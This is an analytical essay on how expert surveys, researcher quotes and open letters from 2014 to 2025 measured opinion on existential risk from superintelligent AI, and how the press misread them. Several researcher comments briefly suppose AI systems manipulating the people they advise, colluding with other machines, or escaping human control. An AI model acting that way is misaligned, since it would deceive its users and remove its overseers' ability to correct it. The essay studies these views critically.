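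The 31% measures the expected harm from human-level machines and whatever comes after them, and only part of it concerns the danger Bostrom's book is about. The 18% for existential catastrophe is closer to that danger, though such a catastrophe could also come from people using the machines against one another. Bostrom's book labels the same results more exactly than the joint paper does, as the long-term impact of HLMI.

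### Two summaries of the same answers

Müller and Bostrom concluded that the experts thought superintelligence was "quite possibly bad for humanity", and that this was reason enough to study its effects "before it is too late". "Quite possibly" fairly describes 31%, and arguably 21% as well. The case for research also depends on whether research would help, which Müller and Bostrom did not ask the experts.

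Müller and Bostrom then offered a more modest version of the argument. They knew of no compelling reason to think that progress in AI would stop, and none to think that superintelligent systems would be good for humanity, so people ought to investigate. This version doesn't depend on the survey. A skeptic could reply that there was no compelling reason to expect the systems to be bad, either, and the disagreement would then be about who has the burden of proof.

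Luke Muehlhauser summarised the same survey in his December 2014 essay for the World Economic Forum and left a much milder impression. He used only the TOP100 answers. He wrote that the outcome "on balance good" had the highest average probability, at 40%, and that existential catastrophe averaged "just 8%".

Muehlhauser ran an institute devoted to this risk, so he had every reason to prefer the 18%. But he chose the group with the best claim to be called AI scientists, and he correctly described the figures as average probabilities. He did not mention, however, that 71 of the 100 authors hadn't answered. He also wrote that AI scientists expected superintelligence within a few decades of HLMI, though the median author thought the chances were even. And he called them "divided" over whether HLMI would be good or bad, but the averages can't show whether individual scientists disagreed.

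Both summaries are accurate about the groups they cover, but experts seem fairly alarmed in the paper's abstract and cautiously hopeful in Muehlhauser's essay. The difference comes almost entirely from the 115 people who had attended the conferences in Thessaloniki and Oxford.

In his book, Bostrom avoided choosing between the TOP100 authors and the combined sample by plotting their results side by side. He concluded only that a wide range of outcomes, with human extinction at one end, "may have a significant chance of occurring".

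### How a probability of 18% became 18% of experts

The press misreported the 18% as a share of the experts surveyed. The mistake seems to have started with an article in the Epoch Times, an American newspaper. NobleSavage, a member of an internet discussion board, copied out its main passage in *What AI Experts Think About the Existential Risk of AI*. According to the article, "a full 18 percent" of 170 leading experts believed that a machine superintelligence, if one emerged, would cause an existential catastrophe. The article said a further 13 percent expected a net negative effect, and "only a slight majority" a positive one.

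The article misreported every average as a percentage of people. It also replaced high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) with superintelligence, an easy mistake to make from the abstract, and described everyone who had attended the conferences as a leading expert. One person on the discussion board asked about the IQ of the 18 percent, although that figure was an average of respondents' estimates.

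Naked Security, the news site of the computer security company Sophos, made the same mistake in a headline on 27 May 2015: *1 in 5 experts believe artificial intelligence will pose an 'existential threat'*. Its report also left out the condition that HLMI must first exist, and said that 18% of experts believed AI "will" one day threaten humanity's existence. It printed the averages for all five outcomes but did not explain that they were averages.

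Naked Security also tried to allow for the people who had not answered. It calculated that even if all of them had chosen "good" or "extremely good", one in twenty prominent researchers would still be expecting "the end of days". The arithmetic is about right, because 18% of 170 is roughly 31 people, or 5.6% of the 549 invited. But respondents gave each outcome a probability instead of choosing one, so the 5.6% is the average probability of catastrophe for everyone invited, on the extreme assumption that every non-respondent would have put it at zero.

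The same day, That's Nonsense, a website that debunks internet hoaxes, covered the story under the headline *18% of experts claim AI will likely lead to end of humanity*. The word "likely" was new. In the article itself, the website wrote only that the 18% believed AI would "possibly" end humanity. It also described them as 18% of 550 leading experts, although only 170 had responded.

The mean sets only an upper limit on how many respondents expected a catastrophe. Anyone who thought catastrophe more likely than not must have given it at least 51%, and for a mean of 18% across 170 answers, there can have been at most about 60 such people. There may have been none, so the true share lies between 0% and about 35%, and the newspapers' 18% could be too high or too low. The limit is tighter for the TOP100 group, whose mean was 8%, so at most 4 of the 29 could have expected a catastrophe.

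The individual answers would settle the question. Müller and Bostrom wrote that they had put the raw data on a companion website, but its results page, PT-AI's *ai polls*, now only refers readers back to the paper.

The journalists' mistake was somewhat understandable. Five options whose percentages add up to 100 look like the results of a multiple-choice poll, and a few pages earlier the same paper has tables from the 2006 Dartmouth conference in which the percentages are shares of the votes. When Grace published answers to a similar question from a later survey, she used a chart that is much harder to misread, with a separate column for each respondent showing how that person had divided the 100%.

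### What respondents wrote about the danger

The form ended with a space for comments, which respondents could sign. Only some respondents commented, so the signed remarks can't replace a count, but they show how differently well-known researchers thought about the same question.

In the PT-AI comments, Stuart Russell was among the more worried. He expected that economic and military pressure would speed up already rapid progress. He thought the development and use of intelligence would be harder to control than those of engineered organisms because intelligence is so general. He ended, "It is time to grow up." Bart Selman called recent successes such as self-driving cars "both exciting and somewhat concerning", and wanted scientists and policymakers to work out how to bring them into society in a positive way.

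The roboticist Wolfram Burgard wrote, "I have no fears in this regard". He looked forward to machines that would make transport, manufacturing and the home safer and more efficient. Stephen Muggleton, a machine learning researcher, thought the present fear of AI was "largely driven by sales of books and films". He added that humanity faced many other long-term existential threats and would need all the intelligence it could engineer to meet them.

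Tom Dietterich wrote that computers were already superhuman at drawing inferences but took few actions on their own, and he saw no commercial reason to build HLMI with broad powers to act. He thought the main danger was therefore that machines limited to giving advice might get their way by manipulating the people they advised. He doubted this would happen, because it would require collusion among several machines with different owners. His argument depends on the premise about commercial incentives, because if companies did find it profitable to let capable machines act on their own, the machines could cause harm without manipulating anyone.

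Benjamin Kuipers commented on "unknown unknowns" and did not discuss harm. He compared AI with the mathematician David Hilbert's hope of mechanising mathematics, which looked much more plausible in 1900 than in 1935, after Kurt Gödel had proved that no formal system could capture all of arithmetic. Kuipers used Gödel's theorem as an example of how an unforeseen obstacle can appear, but he did not think the theorem itself was a barrier to AI.

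Other respondents thought the outcome would depend on who built the machines. Tijn van der Zant, who founded a competition for household robots, expected HLMI that grew out of domestic robots to want to help people. He thought HLMI that grew out of military projects was much less likely to benefit humanity. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who studies AI safety, called the date of arrival "completely irrelevant", whether it was 20 years away or 500, and said people should worry about the impact.

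One comment shows that respondents could interpret the five outcomes differently. David Davenport thought it likely that superior machines would replace humanity, and that this was "probably a good thing", an evolutionary step like the one from Neanderthals to modern humans. Most people would call the replacement of humanity an existential catastrophe. It isn't clear how Davenport classified it, and the table of averages doesn't show whether he called it extremely good.

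Richard Sutton objected that the question assumed a single "impact on humanity", when people have very different ideas of what is good and bad. He also wrote that it neglected the "compared to what" problem. Suppose someone thinks, like Muggleton, that humanity is in danger anyway and that intelligent machines would reduce the danger. That person might expect a future with HLMI to be worse than the present, but would still expect it to be better than a future without HLMI. Müller and Bostrom did not tell respondents which comparison to make.

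### Making doubters assume HLMI

Tom Ziemke found it odd that the form made respondents who didn't believe HLMI would exist assume that it would. He asked in the PT-AI comments whether that wouldn't make the answers very hard to interpret.

He had a point, because the harm question gave doubters no way to express their doubt. They could answer "never" to the question about dates and 0% to the one about superintelligence, but the percentages for harm had to add up to 100, even for a respondent who thought HLMI impossible. Such a person might have imagined a machine from a film, or put everything on "more or less neutral" to avoid answering. Either response would count in the averages as a considered estimate.

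How much this matters depends on how many doubters there were. If they were the 7 respondents who clicked "never" for a 50% chance of HLMI, leaving them out could move the 31% for bad outcomes only to between 28% and 32%, whatever they had answered. If they were the 30 or so who said that no research method would ever contribute to HLMI, the range widens to between 16% and 38%. Reaching either end of that range would require all 30 to have given bad outcomes the same extreme probability, 0% or 100%. That is hard to believe, but the second count still makes the result much less secure than the first.

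Dietterich raised much the same objection to a later survey that also had researchers assume HLMI, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Critics in the article argued that questions framed this way promote the idea of an existential threat.

There is still a good case for asking the question as Müller and Bostrom did, on the assumption that HLMI would exist. Without that assumption, an answer of 1% could come from someone who thought HLMI would be harmless, or from someone who thought it would probably be fatal but would almost certainly never exist. Those two people would give different advice to anyone about to build such a machine. Engineers similarly estimate how many people would drown if a dam failed, even when they are confident it will hold.

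Scott Alexander made a related point on Slate Star Codex about a later survey. He wrote that popular accounts tended to confuse when AI would arrive with whether it would be dangerous, and to dismiss the worry on the grounds that nothing would happen soon. Earlier research had found only a modest correlation between expecting AI early and thinking it dangerous. A single survey question that covers both can't detect this, and readers have to guess which of the two the respondents had in mind.

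## Lists and open letters naming researchers who took the risk seriously

Müller and Bostrom published averages and attached names to only some of the comments. In the first half of 2015, journalists and bloggers, starting with the skeptics, published lists that named individual researchers and quoted each of them.

### Researchers who were not worried

In January 2015 Gates said on Reddit that he was concerned about superintelligence. Within days Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) followed with interviews of four people: Dileep George and Scott Phoenix, founders of the AI startup Vicarious; Yann LeCun, director of AI research at Facebook; and Yoshua Bengio, head of a machine learning laboratory at the University of Montreal. LeCun and Bengio were pioneers of deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks.

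The journalist, Erik Sofge, said he had picked his four sources for their research experience and not for opinions they had already published. That is fairer than searching for quotable skeptics, but four people is a small sample, and two of them came from one company. Sofge still generalized that "genuine A.I. researchers" were "not worried about superintelligence sneaking up on them". He qualified this somewhat a few lines later, writing that the difference between panic and caution was "a matter of degree" and that researchers saw superintelligence as a low-priority topic. He also noted that Bengio had spoken about the present and left the more distant future open.

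Sofge had done the interviews for a print article, which ran in the March issue. Popular Science's *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity* cited George, LeCun and Bengio again to support the claim that "few" people who work in AI were particularly worried, so anyone counting articles would have counted them twice. Bengio said people in his field did worry about "fear-mongering", because someone who believed the claims of extreme danger might attack researchers.

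Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, from February 2015, profiled Andrew Ng, who had taught AI at Stanford and worked on it at Google before moving to the Chinese search company Baidu. Ng saw no way for the software he and his colleagues wrote to "turn evil". He said he didn't work on the problem for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars: it might become serious in hundreds or thousands of years, but nobody could do anything productive about it now.

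The interviewer asked Ng whether he foresaw sentient machines in 40 years, and Ng replied that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. He pointed out that translation programs had processed far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime and still translated much worse than people. The interviewer observed that this didn't answer the question. Ng was more concerned that machines would displace workers faster than industrialisation had.

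By early March the claim had appeared in a Fortune headline, *Many scientists dismiss the fear of robots* (Sherman, 2015). In May, Ramez Naam, a technologist who had managed AI researchers, asked *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* in Marginal Revolution and answered with four quotations. LeCun's was from Sofge's interviews and Ng's was from the February profile. Naam also quoted Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, and Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University.

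Littman worried that trading programs might crash the economy, or that power grids might overreact to fluctuations and cut off electricity to large numbers of people. But he called predictions of computers "suddenly waking up and turning on us" unrealistic. Etzioni thought the popular fear came from confusing intelligence with autonomy, since a machine could be very clever without having a will of its own. Naam argued that nobody would want to buy a self-driving car that had opinions and might ask for a raise.

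Much of this is about consciousness, but Omohundro's chess machine could do harm without being conscious. Etzioni's point is more relevant, because a machine that never acts on its own is easier to control. But his distinction doesn't cover a machine like Omohundro's, which does harm while pursuing a goal that people gave it.

Between them, the two Popular Science articles, the profile of Ng and Naam's post quoted seven AI researchers as unworried.

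### Alexander's counter-list

Scott Alexander replied on Slate Star Codex on 22 May 2015. He complained that Naam had used the same few "cherry-picked" researchers as everyone else and had not mentioned that others disagreed. He then published his own list, with help from people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Life Institute, a volunteer-run group that works to reduce existential risks.

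To qualify for the list, a person had to work in AI or machine learning and be either a full professor at a good university with many highly cited papers or a respected scientist at a big company. They also had to have made several strong statements supporting some view about "a near-term singularity and/or extreme risk from superintelligent AI". (The "singularity" usually means the point at which machines begin to improve themselves and surpass human ability.) The list had twelve people, ten of whom were alive.

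Four of the ten had clearly warned of danger. Stuart Russell wrote that badly aligned machines could cause "perhaps even species-ending problems" if they were more capable than humans. He answered people who saw no risk for centuries with an example from physics. Leo Szilard thought of the neutron chain reaction less than 24 hours after Ernest Rutherford confidently declared that nobody would ever extract atomic energy. Russell also reported that senior researchers who had never publicly expressed concern were privately coming to take the issue seriously. This is hearsay about an unknown number of people, but Russell was well placed to hear it.

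David McAllester, a Chicago computer scientist whose work influenced the chess computer Deep Blue, called the singularity an "incredibly dangerous scenario", according to a Pittsburgh newspaper. He was calmer on his own blog, where he wrote that nobody could predict when human-level AI would come, and that its early stages would be safe, which would give people time to think about the later, more dangerous ones.

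Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, had written in his doctoral dissertation that a superintelligent machine would have nearly absolute power, and that careful preparation might "avert disaster". He expected human-level AI in the mid-2020s and thought the risks would start to matter in practice after that. Steve Omohundro thought all advanced AI systems were likely to develop certain basic drives, and that it was "essential" to understand them.

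Two others had mainly predicted a great change. Marcus Hutter, a theorist at the Australian National University, wrote that this century might bring a technological explosion worthy of the name singularity. He expected some drastic consequences, such as a sudden fall in the value of an individual life, but Alexander quoted no call for precautions from him. Andrew Davison, who works on robot vision at Imperial College London, had taken the idea of a singularity "very seriously" since 2006 and thought it could happen within 20 to 30 years. He tried to avoid opinions about whether it would be good or bad, and his remark that he was "definitely not in the super-optimistic camp" was a sign of unease but hardly a claim of extreme risk.

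Hans Moravec, a roboticist formerly at Carnegie Mellon, looked forward to the superintelligence that the others feared. Alexander quoted a bookseller's description of Moravec's *Robot*, according to which machines would surpass people by 2050 and become "our evolutionary heirs". His inclusion helps to show that an eminent roboticist took superintelligence seriously, but not that eminent roboticists were afraid of it.

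Richard Sutton was at least reconciled to a similar future. He told a Future of Life Institute conference that the machines "will not be under our control", and that humans would inevitably become less important. He wanted social, legal and political arrangements to make sure that this "works out well". Sutton thought part of the danger lay in trying to control the machines, because anyone who made "superintelligent slaves" would end up with "superintelligent adversaries". Russell, by contrast, expected control to become a central problem of the field, as containment is in nuclear fusion.

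Murray Shanahan and Jürgen Schmidhuber are harder to classify. Alexander's evidence for Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College, was the publisher's blurb for an unreleased book. The blurb describes the singularity as both an existential threat and an existential opportunity. Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, expected an intelligence explosion within decades if trends continued, and he called Russell's concerns "reasonable". His proposed "Gödel machine" was a partial remedy. It would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change served its original goals, so its makers could start it on the right path. But he added that other people might build such machines with other goals, and that the machines would then compete.

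The remaining two were Alan Turing, who died in 1954, and I. J. Good, who died in 2009. Their views are good evidence that the idea is old and respectable, but they aren't evidence of what researchers believed in 2015.

The mixture follows from the words "and/or" in Alexander's criterion. A near-term singularity is a belief about *when*, and extreme risk is a belief about *how bad*. Someone who expected superintelligence by 2050 and couldn't wait for it met the standard as well as someone who dreaded it. Alexander also accepted people who had merely said that the subject was important and worth studying. (He was a little loose about seniority, too. Moravec had left his university to found a robotics company, and Omohundro ran a small think tank.)

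Only four of the twelve people on the list were alive and had warned of serious danger in their own words. Sutton and Schmidhuber might also qualify, which would make six. Even four are enough for Alexander's main purpose, which was to answer the retort that people who believed in the danger were "never real experts."

### Whether they disagreed only about timing

Alexander was afraid that his list would make the field look split between believers and skeptics, when he thought the two sides hardly disagreed. The skeptics kept making two points, that human-level AI was nowhere near and that banning AI research would be idiotic, and he said leaders of the movement concerned about AI risk agreed with both.

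He supported this with the dates from the Müller–Bostrom survey and with a collection of published predictions assembled by Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Bostrom's institute. In that collection, Alexander saw no general tendency for people who feared AI to expect it earlier, and the latest date was Armstrong's own. Alexander concluded that the real difference was "about when we should start preparing". He joked that skeptics and believers both wanted a couple of bright people to begin preliminary work, without panic or bans, and differed only in which part they put first.

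Alexander's best evidence came from two people whom the press had presented as skeptics. LeCun had said that even if an AI uprising was very unlikely and very far away, "we still need to think about it", and he suggested ethics panels like those that preceded genetic engineering. Eric Horvitz had told National Public Radio that even if the chance of such scenarios was small, the stakes were high enough to justify "time and effort to be proactive".

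This works well for Ng, whose Mars comparison is entirely about timing, but badly for LeCun. In a Facebook post that Muehlhauser copied to his blog, LeCun called an AI apocalypse "extremely unlikely". He wrote that even with the technology, people would have to make many stupid engineering mistakes and ignore safety altogether, like building a car with no brakes and a 1,000-horsepower engine that nobody could switch off. He marked the post as not really serious, but said he had made the same point in public several times. If LeCun was right, the danger would remain small when human-level AI arrived. Etzioni's objection to confusing intelligence with autonomy doesn't depend on a date either.

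In 2023 LeCun agreed that machines would undoubtedly surpass human intelligence in years or decades, Digital Trends reported, but he still considered fears of a takeover overblown. He and Russell could have agreed on when superintelligence would appear and still disagreed about whether it would be dangerous.

People who agree that somebody should start work may also disagree about how much work to do. A few salaries cost so little that someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% could support them as readily as someone who puts it at 20%. The two would disagree over a large research programme, or over whether to delay a profitable product. Paul Torek, one of Alexander's first commenters, was unhappy with the truce and wanted "more than a few smart people" on the problem. Alexander acknowledged serious differences about urgency. He attributed them to disagreement over whether people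 could deal with the problem when it came, or whether machines might improve so quickly that only earlier preparation would help.

A recent survey gives some support to both sides of this argument. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 people with a background in machine learning, about a tenth of those invited, whether they agreed with nine statements. Field defined "AGI" as systems better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. 42% agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about, which is Ng's position. But 43% agreed that people generally overstated catastrophic risks, and 37% that future AIs would be tools without goals of their own, which is close to Etzioni's. People who held one of these beliefs tended to hold the others, so the dispute about timing was linked to a dispute about what kind of thing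 a superintelligent machine would be.

Most respondents (77%) thought that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Since 43% thought that people exaggerated the risks, and the two figures add up to 120%, at least a fifth of the respondents must have held both views. Alexander had found this combination in LeCun and Horvitz. It was evidently not rare ten years later, though the exact percentages are unreliable because the response rate was 10% and the sample included fellows of an AI safety programme.

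### The open letter of January 2015

Four months before Alexander's post, many people from both lists had signed the same open letter, which followed a Future of Life Institute conference on the future of AI in Puerto Rico from 2 to 4 January 2015. More than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed by 11 January, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge. The number of signatories eventually passed 11,000.

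The Future of Life Institute's letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is short and mild. It begins with AI's progress in speech recognition, image classification and self-driving vehicles. The signatories wrote that the potential benefits are huge and might include the end of disease and poverty, so it is important to find out how to gain them "while avoiding potential pitfalls". They recommended more research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial", and summed up the aim as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". An attached document listed research topics ranging from computer security to economics, law and philosophy.

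The letter does not contain the words "superintelligence", "extinction" or "existential". The closest it comes is mentioning a panel on "Long-Term AI Futures" that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) convened in 2008 and 2009. An engineer concerned only with reliable brakes in self-driving cars could readily have signed it.

The prominent signatories included Russell, Bostrom, Hawking and Musk, but also LeCun, Bengio and Etzioni. Tom Dietterich, then president of the AAAI, signed as well, although he had told Müller and Bostrom that he doubted machines would manipulate their way to power. George and Phoenix of Vicarious were among the earliest to sign, and both are among the ten people credited when AI Magazine printed the letter that December (Russell, Dietterich and colleagues, 2015, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*).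 People who feared superintelligence had organised the letter, yet in the month they signed it, George and Phoenix also appeared in Popular Science as proof that researchers did not fear superintelligence. They weren't contradicting themselves, because the letter and the magazine were about different things.

Some of the press coverage made the letter sound more alarming than it was. CIO's *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly* has a fairly sober headline, but its subheading describes the letter as addressing concerns about AI "developing beyond human control". The institute's own summary in Galef (2015), *January 2015 Newsletter*, was more accurate. It described the letter as an argument for "timely research to make AI more robust and beneficial", and listed coverage by the BBC, the Financial Times, Wired and a dozen others.

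Readers had some reason to suspect a larger worry behind the mild wording. The organisers' mission was to prevent existential risks, and on 15 January Musk, who had recently called AI the biggest existential threat, gave $10 million for research of the kind the letter recommended. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons, quoted his reason for signing as "AI safety is important". But others who signed may not have shared his or the organisers' motives.

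Alexander made a version of this mistake. As part of his evidence for Legg, he mentioned that all three founders of DeepMind had signed the institute's "petition on AI risks". LeCun and Etzioni had also signed it, although Alexander had just quoted LeCun as a skeptic and Naam had just quoted Etzioni as one.

The letter is evidence on one of the four questions, whether anyone should work on the problem now, if "the problem" includes every way an AI system might fail to do what people want. The field's leaders did seem to agree on that question. The letter provides no evidence of how bad they thought superintelligence would be.

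### The statements of 2023 and 2025

Eight years later, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, asked researchers to sign a statement that explicitly mentioned extinction. The one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, published on 30 May 2023, says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside other dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

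Anyone who signed this must have thought the danger was real. But the sentence gives no date, policy or probability, so a signatory might have put the chance of extinction at 1% or at 50%. It also doesn't specify how AI would cause extinction, so people worried about engineered diseases could sign it as well as people worried about superintelligence.

The table shows which of the people named in 2015 are among the prominent signatories of the 2015 letter, and which are among the hundreds of names the Center displays. Longer lists of signatories may include others.

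| Position in 2015 | People | 2015 letter | 2023 statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander's list: warned of danger | Legg, McAllester, Omohundro, Russell | Legg, Omohundro, Russell | All four |
| Alexander's list: hard to place | Schmidhuber, Shanahan | Shanahan | Neither |
| Alexander's list: mainly expected a singularity | Davison, Hutter | Davison | Neither |
| Alexander's list: welcomed or accepted being succeeded | Moravec, Sutton | Neither | Neither |
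| Press presented them as skeptics | Bengio, Etzioni, George, Horvitz, LeCun, Littman, Ng, Phoenix | Bengio, Etzioni, George, Horvitz, LeCun, Phoenix | Bengio, Horvitz |

Signing the 2015 letter did not indicate whether a researcher was worried about the risk. Its prominent signatories include six of the eight supposed skeptics and five of the ten living people on Alexander's list. Signing the 2023 statement is a much better indicator. The four people from his list who signed it are the same four whose words in 2015 amounted to a clear warning.

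The labels given to Bengio and Horvitz in 2015 were poor predictors of whether they would sign the 2023 statement. Reporters had used Horvitz to rebut Gates, but both men signed it. Horvitz may not have changed his mind, since he had told National Public Radio years before that even a small chance of disaster deserved attention. Bengio probably did change his mind. In 2015 he complained about fear-mongering, and in 2023 he said that although existing systems posed no existential risk, more advanced ones could be "catastrophic". His signature is evidence of what he believed in 2023, not a reason to count him among the worried researchers of 2015.

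A missing name is harder to interpret than a signature. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* reported at the time that LeCun had not signed, which fits his other statements. But a person may stay off a list because they never saw it, disliked the wording or worked for a company that discouraged signing. The Center noted that no leaders from Meta, LeCun's employer, had signed. Andrew Barto, who wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning with Sutton, did sign. Sutton's name does not appear. That would be consistent with his view that machines cannot and perhaps should not remain under human control, but his absence might equally be unrelated to that view.

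The Future of Life Institute released a third text on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will do it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. Russell, who was on Alexander's list, and Bengio, who was on the list of unworried researchers, both signed.

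Unlike the 2015 letter, this statement names superintelligence, and it makes a specific demand, which the 2023 statement did not. It is still an imperfect measure of belief in extinction, because its introduction also mentions unemployment, lost freedoms and national security, any of which could be a reason to sign. Russell said in the institute's announcement, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, that he saw the statement as a demand for "adequate safety measures" and not as a ban "in the usual sense".

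People also disagreed about what signing the statement meant. The blogger thezvi, who signed, read it in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* as a narrow request not to build anything that might plausibly be superintelligent under present conditions. The policy writer Dean Ball objected that any real policy to carry it out "would not feel nice to sign", because it would need a global body with enormous power. Alexander defended vague statements, arguing that people must find out that others share their concern before they can work out a plan.

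The institute counted almost 65,000 signatures soon after the release. That number doesn't measure expert opinion, because anyone could sign, and the signatories included Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon.

### What a list can prove

A list proves that the people on it hold a view, provided that they all endorsed the same thing. Sometimes that is enough, because a single example can refute a claim about all experts. Russell's concern would have refuted anyone who said in 2015 that no real expert feared superintelligence, and LeCun's views would have refuted a claim that every serious researcher was frightened.

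Naam asked what AI researchers think, and a list of this kind can't show how common a view is among them. Suppose that 1,000 people in 2015 were eminent enough to meet Alexander's standard. If only 2% of them feared superintelligence, he would have had 20 names to choose from, twice as many as the living people he found. He could have written the same post if 60% of them did. The skeptics could also have filled their articles from a small minority, so long as it included LeCun and Ng. The same limit applies to the eminent names Dafoe and Russell cited in their reply to Etzioni in November 2016.

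The shortness of a list might still be informative. Alexander searched with the help of two organisations that were well placed to know who was sympathetic, and he found four living people who had clearly warned of the risk. This suggests that few eminent researchers were saying such things repeatedly and in public, though it doesn't show how many believed them. Davison introduced his own remarks as "going out on a limb in the proper scientific circles", while nobody quoted in Popular Science seems to have felt that being unworried put their reputation at risk. If others felt the same pressure as Davison, public statements would undercount the worried.

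Harald K, one of Alexander's readers, raised a different difficulty. He compared AI researchers to astrophysicists who believe in microbes on Mars, arguing that people who are optimistic about such things are more likely to enter the field, so it is no surprise to find some there. Alexander replied that people who dismissed researchers as biased could not also dismiss outsiders as ignorant, or they would have "successfully ruled out ever trusting anyone". Another reader, Steve Johnson, pointed out that both groups might be untrustworthy, each for its own reason. Johnson's logic was right, but his point counts equally against the reassurance that Naam and Popular Science had offered, because that also came from AI researchers.

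Counting signatures is more informative when someone else has chosen the group in advance. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for their work on deep learning. Nobody had selected the three for their opinions about extinction, and two of them, Hinton and Bengio, were concerned enough to sign the 2023 statement. LeCun did not sign. Bengio seems to have changed his mind, though, and in a group of three, one such change moves the result by 33 percentage points.

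## The 2016 poll of AAAI Fellows

Neither Naam's list nor Alexander's could show how many researchers held a given view. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and one of the skeptics Naam had quoted, tried to find out by polling the Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). The AAAI, a scientific society, gives researchers that title for what Etzioni described as "significant, sustained contributions to the field".

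In early March 2016 the AAAI sent an anonymous one-question survey to 193 Fellows on Etzioni's behalf. Etzioni defined a superintelligence, following Bostrom, as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in nearly all fields, among which he counted social skills, general wisdom and creativity in science. He then asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Within about a week he had 80 answers, a response rate of 41%. Etzioni (2016) published the results that September in MIT Technology Review, under the headline *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity*.

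| Answer | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Each Fellow seems to have picked one of these four options, though AI Impacts notes that they may instead have entered numbers that Etzioni grouped afterwards.

The first ten years ended in March 2026 without a machine that met Bostrom's definition, so all 80 Fellows were right not to expect one by then. The next date, March 2041, is more than fourteen years away.

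### From dates to danger

Etzioni added the last two rows together. Of the 80 Fellows, 74 (92.5%) thought superintelligence was more than 25 years away or would never come. He concluded that for them it was "beyond the foreseeable horizon". The headline turned this into a claim that the experts saw no threat to humanity, and a subtitle added that "few believe AI is a threat to humanity".

The addition is correct, but the rest depends on premises that Etzioni did not put to the Fellows. One is that nobody can foresee anything more than 25 years ahead. But the 54 Fellows who chose "more than 25 years" were forecasting that superintelligence would arrive.

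Another premise of Etzioni's argument is that a danger more than 25 years away isn't a threat. Bostrom and Muehlhauser expected superintelligence to arrive late but still wanted research to start early, because they thought the research would take decades. If it took thirty years, a Fellow who expected superintelligence in 2050 would have wanted the research to begin by 2020. Stuart Russell, who was publicly warning of the danger, answered "more than 25 years" and later objected in print to Etzioni's use of his answer.

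Etzioni also treated each answer as if the Fellow were sure of it. Suppose a Fellow gave superintelligence a 20% chance of arriving by 2041, a 50% chance of arriving later and a 30% chance of never arriving. The best single answer for that person is "more than 25 years", which leaves no trace of the 20%. If all 54 thought this way, and the other 26 were certain of their answers, the average probability of superintelligence by 2041 would be:

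(54 × 0.2 + 6) ÷ 80 = 21%

That is nearly three times the 7.5% in the table. The 20% is hypothetical, and the Fellows may have been much more confident than it implies. Müller and Bostrom avoided this problem by asking respondents for the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of high-level machine intelligence.

The 20 Fellows who answered "never", a quarter of those who responded, come closest to supporting the headline, since people have no reason to fear a machine they think will never exist. Even some of them might have worried about a machine that fell short of Bostrom's definition, which includes general wisdom and social skills. A Fellow could doubt that a computer would ever be wise and still fear one that was far better than people at engineering or hacking.

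The poll therefore shows roughly when respondents expected superintelligence and, in part, whether they expected it at all. Etzioni did not ask how bad the outcome might be or whether anyone should work on the problem.

### What "more than 25 years" covers

Two-thirds of the respondents chose "more than 25 years", which was the only answer open to a Fellow who expected superintelligence in 2042 or to one who expected it in 2516. The poll therefore shows very little about the dates most of them had in mind. The median date can't be recovered either, because with 80 answers it lies between the 40th and the 41st, both in the "more than 25 years" group. The poll shows only that the median Fellow expected superintelligence after March 2041, if "never" counts as later than every date.

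At least one Fellow gave a narrower answer in a comment: "Way, way, way more than 25 years. Centuries most likely. But not never." Carmichael (2016), who interviewed Etzioni for *The Beginner's Guide to the A.I. Apocalypse, 2016 Edition*, wrote in that article that "many" would have answered "several centuries from now" if they could. This may be true, but there is no count to support it.

The distinction matters for what people should do. Someone born in 2016 would be 26 in 2042. A reader of RedQ's 2016 blog post *Bostrom S.A.I.?* commented that there was "a vast space between 25 years and never" and that 26 years seemed very near for something so disruptive. The post's subtitle is "Scientists Say 'Not In My Lifetime!'", which would be a reasonable summary only if the scientists had been quite old or had chosen "never".

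The poll would have been much more informative with another option, such as "more than 100 years". If most of the 54 had chosen it, Etzioni would have had good evidence that his colleagues thought superintelligence was far off.

### The case for Etzioni's poll

As a survey of when leading researchers expected superintelligence, the poll had two advantages over the Müller–Bostrom survey. The AAAI had honoured its Fellows for their research, so Etzioni didn't have to rely on people who had come to a conference about the future of AI. The poll also had a higher response, with 80 Fellows (41%) replying, compared with 29 (29%) of the TOP100 authors.

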